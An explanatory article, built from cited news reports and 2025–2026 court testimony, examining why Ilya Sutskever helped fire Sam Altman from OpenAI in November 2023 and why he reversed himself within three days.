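# Ilya Sutskever's reversal on firing Sam Altman, November 2023

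## What did Sutskever do between 17 and 22 November 2023?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until he left in 2024. In November 2023 he sat on its board. On Friday the 17th he and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. On Monday the 20th he wrote publicly that he regretted it and signed a letter in which most of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. By Wednesday Altman had his job back and Sutskever had lost his seat on the board.

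Sutskever was well known in AI before OpenAI existed. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, describe him as one of the three scientists behind AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that many in the field treat as the start of modern AI. They add that Elon Musk recruited him to help found OpenAI. He turned down $6 million a year from Google to join, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, WIRED's account of his 2026 court appearance. By the autumn of 2023, he and Jan Leike also jointly led the company's superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves.

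### Six directors, four votes

OpenAI's legal structure allowed its chief scientist to help fire its chief executive, which a chief scientist can rarely do. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* traces the history of that structure. The founders set OpenAI up in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 they needed far more money for computing than a nonprofit could easily raise, so the nonprofit created a commercial arm in which investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. The nonprofit's board kept control of the entire organization, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on it. The outside directors held no shares in the company, and the board's formal duty was to OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) benefits everyone.

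On the morning of 17 November, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

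Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains. A majority of six is four. The outside directors had three votes between them, so they needed one of the three insiders. Altman would hardly have voted to dismiss himself, and Brockman, who resigned over the decision within hours, was no likelier. That left Sutskever. Had he refused, the vote could at best have split three against three, and Altman would have stayed. (The board had been larger. With Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd still on it, the threshold would have been five.)

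The directors removed Brockman from the board along with Altman, which left four members and made three votes a majority. The outside directors could now carry a vote without Sutskever, whose vote had tipped the decision on Friday. On Monday, he could not bring Altman back unless two of them agreed.

### Friday 17 November

The most detailed account of the dismissal from that day is a post by Brockman, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reproduces in full. Altman reposted it, so it amounts to a joint account by the two men who lost their seats. Brockman wrote that Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night, asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon.

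At 12:19 pm Sutskever texted Brockman asking for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent the link. On the call Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job because he was "vital to the company". OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before. As far as Brockman and Altman could tell, the rest of the management team found out afterwards. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Microsoft heard one minute before the public did.

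In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) named Murati interim chief executive and gave one reason for the dismissal. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The directors gave no example. They also described Brockman as stepping down as chairman, a milder wording than his own, but did not list him among the four remaining directors.

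Brockman quit later that day. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, resigned as well.

At a company-wide meeting that Friday, employees asked Sutskever whether the removal had been a coup. He said he could see why someone would choose that word, but he disagreed with it and described the removal as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it".

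### The weekend

Pressure on the board built quickly. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, lists Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global among the investors reportedly working to get Altman reinstated. On Saturday, the press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but a deadline passed without a deal. The directors also considered other options and briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company.

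By Sunday the board no longer had the support of Murati, whom it had chosen as interim chief executive two days earlier. She was trying to rehire both Altman and Brockman, and told staff she had invited Altman to the San Francisco headquarters. He came, and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge, saying he would never wear one again.

The talks failed that night, and Sutskever again brought the news. Reuters, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that he told staff Altman would not return and Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would become interim chief executive. He said the directors stood by their decision, and that Altman's behaviour and dealings with the board had undermined the company's ability to supervise the development of AI. Reuters could not verify the statement at the time, but Shear was appointed as reported. Employees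 "streamed out" of the building.

A few hours later, just before 3 am Eastern time on Monday (still Sunday in San Francisco), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on X that Altman and Brockman would be joining Microsoft. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he wrote that the two men would lead a new AI research team "together with colleagues" and have whatever resources they needed. He did not specify how many colleagues. OpenAI's staff understood the offer to cover all of them, and the Financial Times likewise reported that Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI who chose to come, in an article carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

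### Monday 20 November

On the morning of Monday 20 November, shortly before OpenAI employees released their letter, Sutskever posted on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he "never intended to harm OpenAI" and that he loved what he and his colleagues had built. He promised to "do everything I can to reunite the company", but did not write that the charge against Altman was false.

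Sutskever's name then appeared on the employee letter. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a WIRED report from the same day, prints the whole text. The staff demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that all current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a technology executive and Hurd a former member of OpenAI's board. Otherwise the signatories "may choose to resign" and move to the new Microsoft subsidiary, a step they said they would take "imminently".

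Sutskever was in a strange position, since he was one of the four directors to whom the letter was addressed. The Financial Times described the threat as aimed at the three directors who were holding out. That may have been its practical meaning by Monday evening, but the text makes no exception for a director who had changed his mind. By signing it, Sutskever called for his own resignation, though he did not announce one. He also signed a complaint that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests, a change he had announced to the staff the night before. And he endorsed the charge that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, although that autumn he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the outside directors. The staff had not been given the memo, so their complaint was fair as far as they knew.

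The number of signatures rose all day. All times are Eastern.

- Early on Monday: 490, the figure in the first version of WIRED's story, which survives in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*.
- 9:36 am: more than 500, according to Windows Central (2023). An hour later Hetzner and Ivanova were still reporting more than 500, out of a workforce they put at 700.
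- 5:10 pm: 738 out of around 770, in WIRED's updated report.
- End of the day: 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times.

Early reports disagree about the size of the staff, so the first percentages are uncertain. The last two counts are close, and by either one almost the whole company had signed. The signatures don't show how many employees would have left, because the letter said only that they "may choose to resign". One person close to the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to find out how many would.

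### The agreement of 21–22 November

The standoff continued after the post and the letter. On Monday night D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still refusing to resign. Investors were looking into legal action, and Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" would resume in the morning. The board's new chief executive, Shear, was no more dependable an ally than Murati had been. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* records that he threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

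They reached a settlement late on Tuesday the 21st, and Altman was chief executive again on the 22nd. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a mass departure, and Nadella's job guarantee in particular. That is plausible, since the guarantee made it easier for employees to leave. But investors and Shear also applied pressure during the same two days, and it is hard to say how much each factor influenced the three directors who gave way.

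The staff did not get everything they had asked for. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat after holding firm through Monday. Hurd did not join. Toner and McCauley left the board, as did Sutskever, even though he had publicly changed sides. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

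In messages to the company later that month, Altman and Taylor set out the new arrangements. Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him, and that they were discussing how Sutskever could keep working at OpenAI. He added that the company had lost no employees.

### The sources

The public acts of that week are well documented, since the announcement, Brockman's post, Sutskever's post and the employee letter all survive in full. Private events are harder to establish because the news reports of 2023 rely heavily on unnamed people, some of whom had a side in the dispute. Later accounts come from named people, including Brockman, in a podcast interview on the website Farnam Street, and the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao, in books published in 2025. Sutskever gave his own fullest account under oath in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk filed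 that suit in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI called the case an attempt to hobble a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Lawyers questioned Sutskever before the trial, on 1 October 2025 (the deposition), and he testified to the jury in Oakland for about an hour on 11 May 2026 (the trial testimony). These sworn accounts carry more weight than anonymous quotations, but the deposition took place nearly two years after the events, and in it Sutskever often answered that he did not remember.

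## Why did Sutskever want Altman removed?

Before the dismissal, Sutskever set out his case against Altman in a memo for the outside directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. In his deposition two years later, Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view at the time and said he had thought the appropriate action was "termination".

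The memo is the best evidence of Sutskever's reasons, because he wrote it before the firing went wrong and before Musk sued. It is much weaker evidence that its charges against Altman were true, because most of the material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and Sutskever checked very little of it.

### How the memo came about

In a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Keach Hagey described an email in which Sutskever asked Toner for a call, which was unusual because the two rarely spoke outside board meetings. On the call he was hesitant, and his main hint was that she should talk to Murati more. Sutskever testified that he was not one of Hagey's sources. He did recall a conversation with Toner about Altman's management, and said he had seldom dealt with her or McCauley in 2023.

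Toner said on a TED podcast in 2024 that, in October 2023, two executives began telling the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt able to share before. The executives said they could not trust him and did not think he was the right person to lead the company to AGI, and they sent screenshots. Toner did not name them, but her description fits Sutskever and Murati.

The outside directors then asked for evidence, so Sutskever wrote the memo to support accusations he had already made in conversation. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who had said something like "do you have screenshots?", but he acknowledged that all three might have asked together.

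Sutskever sent the memo only to those three, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it might leak. He said he kept it from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." That fear makes sense if one already believes the memo, but the secrecy also prevented Altman from answering the charges before the directors acted.

Sutskever sent the board a second, similar memo criticising Brockman, but much less is known about it. At the deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

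Accounts of the memos' length differ, probably because there were two of them. Sutskever agreed under oath that the Altman memo was 52 pages long. The New Yorker, in an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, counted about 70 pages across both memos. A rough guess is therefore that the Brockman memo was about 18 pages long.

### The year of waiting

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the memo existed. Hagey wrote that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow a change of chief executive, and Sutskever confirmed this in the deposition. He said the condition was "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." Several directors left in quick succession in 2023, which gave him that board and lowered the number of votes he needed.

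Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for "at least a year", but objected to the word "planning" because the idea had not seemed feasible until those departures.

One report of his trial testimony seems to contradict this. According to the headline and opening sentence of Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he collected evidence for the board for about a year. But the next paragraph reports that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, which matches his deposition. Bloomberg Government likewise reported that he had thought about his concerns for a year. Reuters most likely combined two separate answers. A year of collecting evidence would also fit badly with his memo, which he wrote at the directors' request and filled mostly with Murati's screenshots.

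Sutskever told the jury he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". A social-media summary of the deposition, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI*, described this as a plot lasting more than a year. That overstates it, because by his own account Sutskever did not think Altman could be removed during that period.

### What he accused Altman of

Sutskever built the memo out of many small incidents, "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". The deposition covers these:

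- **Legal advice.** Altman allegedly misreported what a company lawyer had said about a safety review.
- **Jakub Pachocki.** Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how he would run the company. Sutskever called this lying, and said it had set Pachocki against him.
- **The Amodeis.** Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand. He also wrote that Altman had pitted Amodei's sister Daniela against Murati.
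- **Retaliation.** Altman allegedly retaliated, in subtle ways, after Murati gave him critical feedback.
- **Y Combinator.** Altman had supposedly lost his earlier job, running this startup investor, for similar behaviour.

The items differ a good deal in weight. The Amodeis left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so their quarrels were about three years old by the time of the memo. Failing to turn down an unreasonable demand is weak management, but hardly a lie. Sutskever heard the Y Combinator story from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since denied that it fired Altman. Graham says Altman had to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

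The incident with Pachocki is different because Sutskever witnessed it directly, as one of the two people Altman was talking to.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

The legal-advice incident bears most directly on safety, and the sworn evidence for it has improved the most since 2023. It concerned a faster and cheaper version of the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in early November 2023. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board (DSB) reviewed new models before release. Sutskever titled this part of the memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer.

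According to the allegation, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the DSB, but when she asked Kwon, his answer did not match what Altman had told her.

Sutskever could support almost none of this himself when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025. The screenshots were Murati's, and he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had been for or against a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had thought he did at the time.

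On 6 May 2026, the jury heard Murati's own account in a recorded deposition. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told the truth when he said the legal department had cleared the model to skip review. She answered "no". The Verge reported that she had checked with Kwon and found that he and Altman were telling her different things. She also said she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

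Murati's testimony strengthens Sutskever's case, because she took part in the exchange and has now repeated under oath a charge he could only pass on. It also narrows the charge. If she is right, the model did get its review, and the remaining complaint is that Altman made a false statement to his own chief technology officer. Her testimony is better evidence that the accounts differed than that he meant to deceive her, since two people can come away from a talk with a lawyer with different ideas of what the lawyer advised.

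Altman testified the following week and denied in general terms that he had been dishonest. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said there had been "misunderstandings", and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

### One main witness

Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. They included private texts between Altman and Brockman and her written review of Altman. She was also his source for a claim about how Brockman had left Stripe, a payments company where he used to work. Sutskever put the claim in the memo without asking Brockman about it.

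Sutskever could have checked what Murati told him, but he did not speak to Kwon, Lightcap, or Diane Yoon, who had sat in on the meetings between Altman and Murati. Asked why, he said that it hadn't occurred to him: "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." His memo named several colleagues and suggested that the directors talk to some of them, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone ever had, and he had not raised it with the other directors.

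By 2025 he thought differently about this kind of evidence, saying he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this" and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. So he was criticising his method, but had found nothing that showed the claims to be wrong.

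Murati's 2026 testimony supports almost every point in the memo's opening charge. She said Altman was "not always" candid with her, undermined her as chief technology officer, and set executives against one another. She was also the memo's main source, so her testimony isn't independent confirmation. It does add some weight to the charge, because it shows that Sutskever reported her faithfully and that she stands by her account under oath.

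Toner told the court that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) reports that she tied the pattern to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She had learned part of this from Sutskever and Murati, but knew part of it herself. In the 2024 podcast she made two complaints that do not depend on Murati: the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

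Dario Amodei also kept notes on Altman, which appear in the New Yorker investigation alongside Sutskever's memos. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he left OpenAI on bad terms and now runs its chief rival, but he had complaints of his own from years of working directly with Altman. These accounts make it hard to treat the memo as Sutskever merely writing down Murati's personal grievance, even though some of its individual stories remain unproven.

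### Bad management and fear for AGI

Accounts of Sutskever's motive often present two explanations as rivals. One is that he thought Altman was a dishonest and divisive manager, and the other is that he feared what would happen if Altman controlled AGI. The memo supports the first. The second rests largely on Karen Hao's reporting. She wrote that Sutskever told colleagues he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Fortune (2025) cited her work when it listed Sutskever and Murati among the executives who had questioned Altman's fitness for the job.

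Sutskever's trial testimony connects his complaint about Altman's management to his fear about safety. According to Reuters, he said that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals. On that view, the fear follows from the management complaint. A board relies on its chief executive for the information it needs to supervise the company. A body like the DSB can't do its job if executives can avoid its review by misquoting a lawyer. And leaders who distrust one another are less likely to make dangerous decisions well. The same management would also be bad at a furniture company, but it would do less harm there.

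Sutskever believed that OpenAI might build AGI, so he had reason to find even ordinary faults in Altman intolerable. This also explains why he wanted Altman removed, which looks extreme as a response to office politics.

Murati, who saw the same incidents, took a milder view of them in her testimony. According to The Verge, she said that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her work. This is consistent with her attempt to bring him back that weekend, but harder to reconcile with Hao's report that she told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI.

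### Jakub Pachocki's promotion

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a less flattering explanation in an email to Nadella and other Microsoft executives on the Sunday after the firing. Internal Tech Emails later published the email from the court record. Scott wrote that Sutskever had been at odds with Altman for some time, in part because researchers and product teams were competing for computing power. He also described a personal cause. According to Scott, Altman had promoted Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever and was now making faster progress, and Sutskever had taken it very hard.

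The New York Times gave a similar account that December. It reported that Pachocki's promotion angered Sutskever and that he told directors he might leave, which some of them took as an ultimatum. Sutskever's lawyer denied that he had threatened to quit.

Scott was well informed about OpenAI, but he wrote as an outsider, two days after the firing, to help Microsoft's head of communications with a timeline. He called his account "our best understanding". He may also have heard the story mostly from people on Altman's side, whom Microsoft was then trying to hire.

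The sworn record gives this explanation some support. In the part of the memo about Pachocki, Sutskever complained that Altman had undermined both him and Murati, which clearly bothered him. But Altman promoted Pachocki in the autumn of 2023, when Sutskever had already been thinking about removing Altman for at least most of a year. The promotion may have sharpened his resentment, or made him readier to act once the board had changed. The rivalry can't have given him the idea, though, unless it began long before the promotion or he misremembers the dates. His resentment also doesn't show that the complaint was false. Someone who hears his boss tell a rival one thing and himself another has evidence for a complaint as well as a personal reason to be angry.

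### Q*

Within days of the firing, many people believed a more dramatic theory, that Sutskever must have seen something in the laboratory. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

Reuters reported a possible explanation on 22 November 2023. Citing unnamed people, it said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought might threaten humanity, and it connected the warning with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). The model could solve mathematics problems at primary-school level, which excited researchers because language models of the time were unreliable at that kind of reasoning. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge then cited another unnamed source, who said that the board had never received one and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Altman later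 called the story an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed.

Nothing in Sutskever's sworn account of his reasons supports the theory that a frightening discovery in the autumn of 2023 led him to act. He described a long-standing judgement of Altman's character and a wait for the right board, and a discovery that autumn explains neither. If a frightening result had been the reason, it would probably appear in the document written that autumn to persuade three directors to dismiss Altman, but the incidents he was asked about were all about people.

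### Safety against commerce

The last explanation is that Sutskever wanted OpenAI to slow down and Altman wanted to sell products. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate and worked with him on AlexNet. Fortune (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and people interested in profits, like Altman, didn't. A later article, Fortune (2024), reports that Sutskever raised the alarm about Altman's inattention to the risks of AI. There was certainly an argument inside the company, which *The Information*'s "Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'" reported as soon as the firing became public.

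Hinton knows Sutskever well but has never worked at OpenAI, and people closer to the decision contradicted this account almost at once. In an internal memo the morning after the firing, Lightcap blamed a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance", according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. He also ruled out the company's safety practices as a cause. When Emmett Shear took over as interim chief executive, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising the models. The law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever for its investigation, found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

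Each of these sources had some reason to reassure customers and investors, but they agree with the sworn evidence. Sutskever asked the directors to dismiss Altman because he thought they could not believe what Altman told them. He did not ask for a slower release schedule or more computing power. Commercial pressure still affected how he saw the danger, because the faster OpenAI released new models, the more it depended on Altman to say honestly whether anyone had checked them.

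## Why did he change sides within three days?

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he changed sides to try to save OpenAI. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the jury, as quoted in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he gave the same reason for signing the employee letter. When the board reinstated Altman later that week, Sutskever voted in favour, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

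The deposition is less helpful on this point. Musk's lawyer asked why the board had agreed to resign and restore Altman. Sutskever asked whether the question was about the board's reasons or his own for supporting the move, and the lawyer asked for the board's first. The transcript posted online then skips more than a hundred pages, so Sutskever's reasons come mainly from the trial.

His reasoning, in steps, was roughly this:

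1. Without Altman, OpenAI would collapse.
2. Its collapse would harm the mission.
3. So Altman should return.

Sutskever never stated the argument this formally, but he testified to both premises. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that Altman's return would harm the mission less than the collapse would. That was a big assumption for someone who, a few weeks earlier, had thought Altman should be fired for his conduct.

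### "It was a Hail Mary"

Sutskever used the phrase "Hail Mary" in court, but reporters disagree about whether he was describing his reversal or the firing. The term comes from American football, where it means a long, desperate pass. Piedmont Exedra gives the phrase as part of his answer when a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself, and Observer also applies it to the reversal. ABC7 News and an online summary of KQED's *OpenAI's "Hail Mary"* connect it with the firing.

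He was more likely talking about the reversal. Piedmont Exedra is the only one of these outlets that reports the question he was answering. The phrase also suggests desperation, which fits his call on Monday morning for his own board to resign better than it fits the firing. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, had waited until he had the votes, and did not expect much of a reaction from staff. Only the official transcript could settle the matter.

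If this reading is right, he was not claiming that Altman's return would put things right. He thought it might keep the company alive.

### Would OpenAI have collapsed without Altman?

The employee letter and Microsoft's offer are the strongest evidence for the first premise, since OpenAI could hardly have continued without most of its researchers and engineers. But threatening to resign is easier than resigning, so some of the employees who signed the letter might have stayed.

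Sutskever knew less about this over the weekend than the public did. According to Reuters, he testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and was not at first aware of Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff. But in the deposition he recalled a meeting where the executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back. The executives knew the company well, but they also wanted Altman back, so their warning both informed the board and put pressure on it.

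On Sunday night Sutskever was still telling staff that Altman would not return. He posted his regret the next morning. In between, Microsoft announced its offer and employees began signing the letter. This made the executives' warning much more credible, because staff now had another employer to go to and were signing a threat to join it. The timing fits his explanation well, but it can't show what he privately thought on Sunday, when he was speaking for the whole board.

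Murati has backed the first premise twice. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", The Verge reports. Then, at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked her what would have happened if she had acted differently. Murati answered, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded" (transcript, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*, 2026).

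Murati's answer was about her own intervention, and The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports it that way. Some coverage made it about Altman instead. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's story, has her saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. In practice the two are close, since much of what she did that weekend was aimed at bringing him back. But she also told Chang that the board had no transition plan and had put little thought into bringing the team along. If she is right, much of the danger came from how the directors fired Altman, and a better-prepared board might have managed without him, but by Monday it was too late to prepare.

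Another difficulty with the first premise is that people who believed it helped to make it true. Chang asked Murati about a remark in Toner's testimony, that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and had not realised that she was the wind. The same could be said of Sutskever. Once the chief scientist, who had told Altman he was fired, signed a letter demanding him back, OpenAI had even less chance of carrying on under someone else. He may still have been right to sign, since his loyalty to the board would not have kept some 700 colleagues if they were leaving anyway. But nobody can tell from the outcome how OpenAI would have fared if he and Murati had stood by the decision.

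The choices were also less stark than Altman's return or ruin. The three outside directors held out for a day and a half after Sutskever's post, and the company survived. They won concessions the employee letter had not offered, such as the investigation. Sutskever's fear of collapse was reasonable, but he gave way before finding out what the board could get by waiting.

### Would its collapse have harmed the mission?

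At the same meeting with the directors, the executives argued that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had agreed with her, he said he could imagine agreeing in some extreme hypothetical case, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

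His account does not include Toner's reasons, but the remark makes some sense. OpenAI's mission is a goal for the whole world, and the company is only one means of reaching it. If the directors had concluded that the company was likely to build AGI under a chief executive whose word they could not trust, closing it might have served the mission better than keeping it open. The principle also helps in negotiation, because directors who will accept anything to keep the company alive have to give in to anyone who can credibly threaten to destroy it.

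Sutskever accepted the principle, at least for extreme cases. He and Toner differed over whether November 2023 was such a case, which depends on what would have replaced OpenAI. Many of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and kept working on AGI under Altman and Brockman, with no nonprofit board above them. For directors who distrusted Altman, that could easily have been worse than having him back at OpenAI.

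The best objection to Sutskever's reasoning is that giving in also damaged the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley, in recorded testimony the jury heard on 7 May 2026, said she had believed OpenAI's structure was built "to resist pressure from investors". If staff and investors could force the board to take back a chief executive within five days, the board had much less power to dismiss him than it had seemed. The second premise includes the harm of a collapse but leaves out this loss of power. Sutskever may still have been right that a weakened board was better than a company without staff.

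### Signing the letter without trusting Altman

This argument does not depend on Altman being honest. Someone could think him unfit to run OpenAI and still want him back because the alternative was worse. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had reasoned in much the same way.

Campbell testified that she signed the employee letter only because she feared that, without Altman, the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She had thought his return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced, although the letter had demanded that the old board resign.

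Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and one employee can't show how many others felt as she did. But her testimony shows that a signature on the letter, including Sutskever's, did not necessarily mean confidence in Altman.

### What he expected from the staff

Sutskever had misjudged how OpenAI's employees would react. In her Wall Street Journal article, Hagey wrote that he was astounded by their anger because he had expected them to cheer. In the deposition, he denied expecting them to cheer and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

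On either version he was badly wrong, perhaps partly because of whom he had talked to. He had spent months discussing Altman with Murati, who had her own complaints, and had kept the memo secret from almost everyone else at the company, so he had little chance to learn how popular Altman was.

The board made things worse by giving the staff no example of what Altman had done wrong. McCauley testified that after the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what the two men said.

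This mistake supports Sutskever's own explanation and makes the speed of his reversal easier to understand. When he voted to dismiss Altman, he did not think he was risking the company, but over the weekend he learned that he was. That alone could have changed his mind about the firing, even if his opinion of Altman stayed the same.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

Over the weekend, Sutskever also saw how little he had in common with the other directors. By his account, Toner told the board on Saturday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very soon after they began.

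Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea of OpenAI merging with Anthropic. Asked why, he said only that he did not want the merger. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive. At the trial he said, more mildly, that he was "not excited" about merging with another company.

Sutskever already had doubts about Toner. In October 2023 she had published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. A few weeks before he joined her in removing Altman, he had discussed her possible departure from the board with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

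The merger proposal gave him a concrete reason to fear what the board might do next. With Altman and Brockman gone, the three outside directors had enough votes to approve a merger over his objection. He had put so much of his life into OpenAI that a takeover by a rival might have felt like another way of losing it. But the merger can't be the whole explanation, or even what finally changed his mind, because the talks were over by Sunday and he was still defending the board's decision that night.

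### Murati's change of position

Murati was both Sutskever's main source and the board's first choice to replace Altman, so her change of position cost him a good deal.

The Verge reports that Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning, about whether he could return and what would happen next. In one exchange that the jury saw, Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Murati was then the first person to sign the employee letter, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's book.

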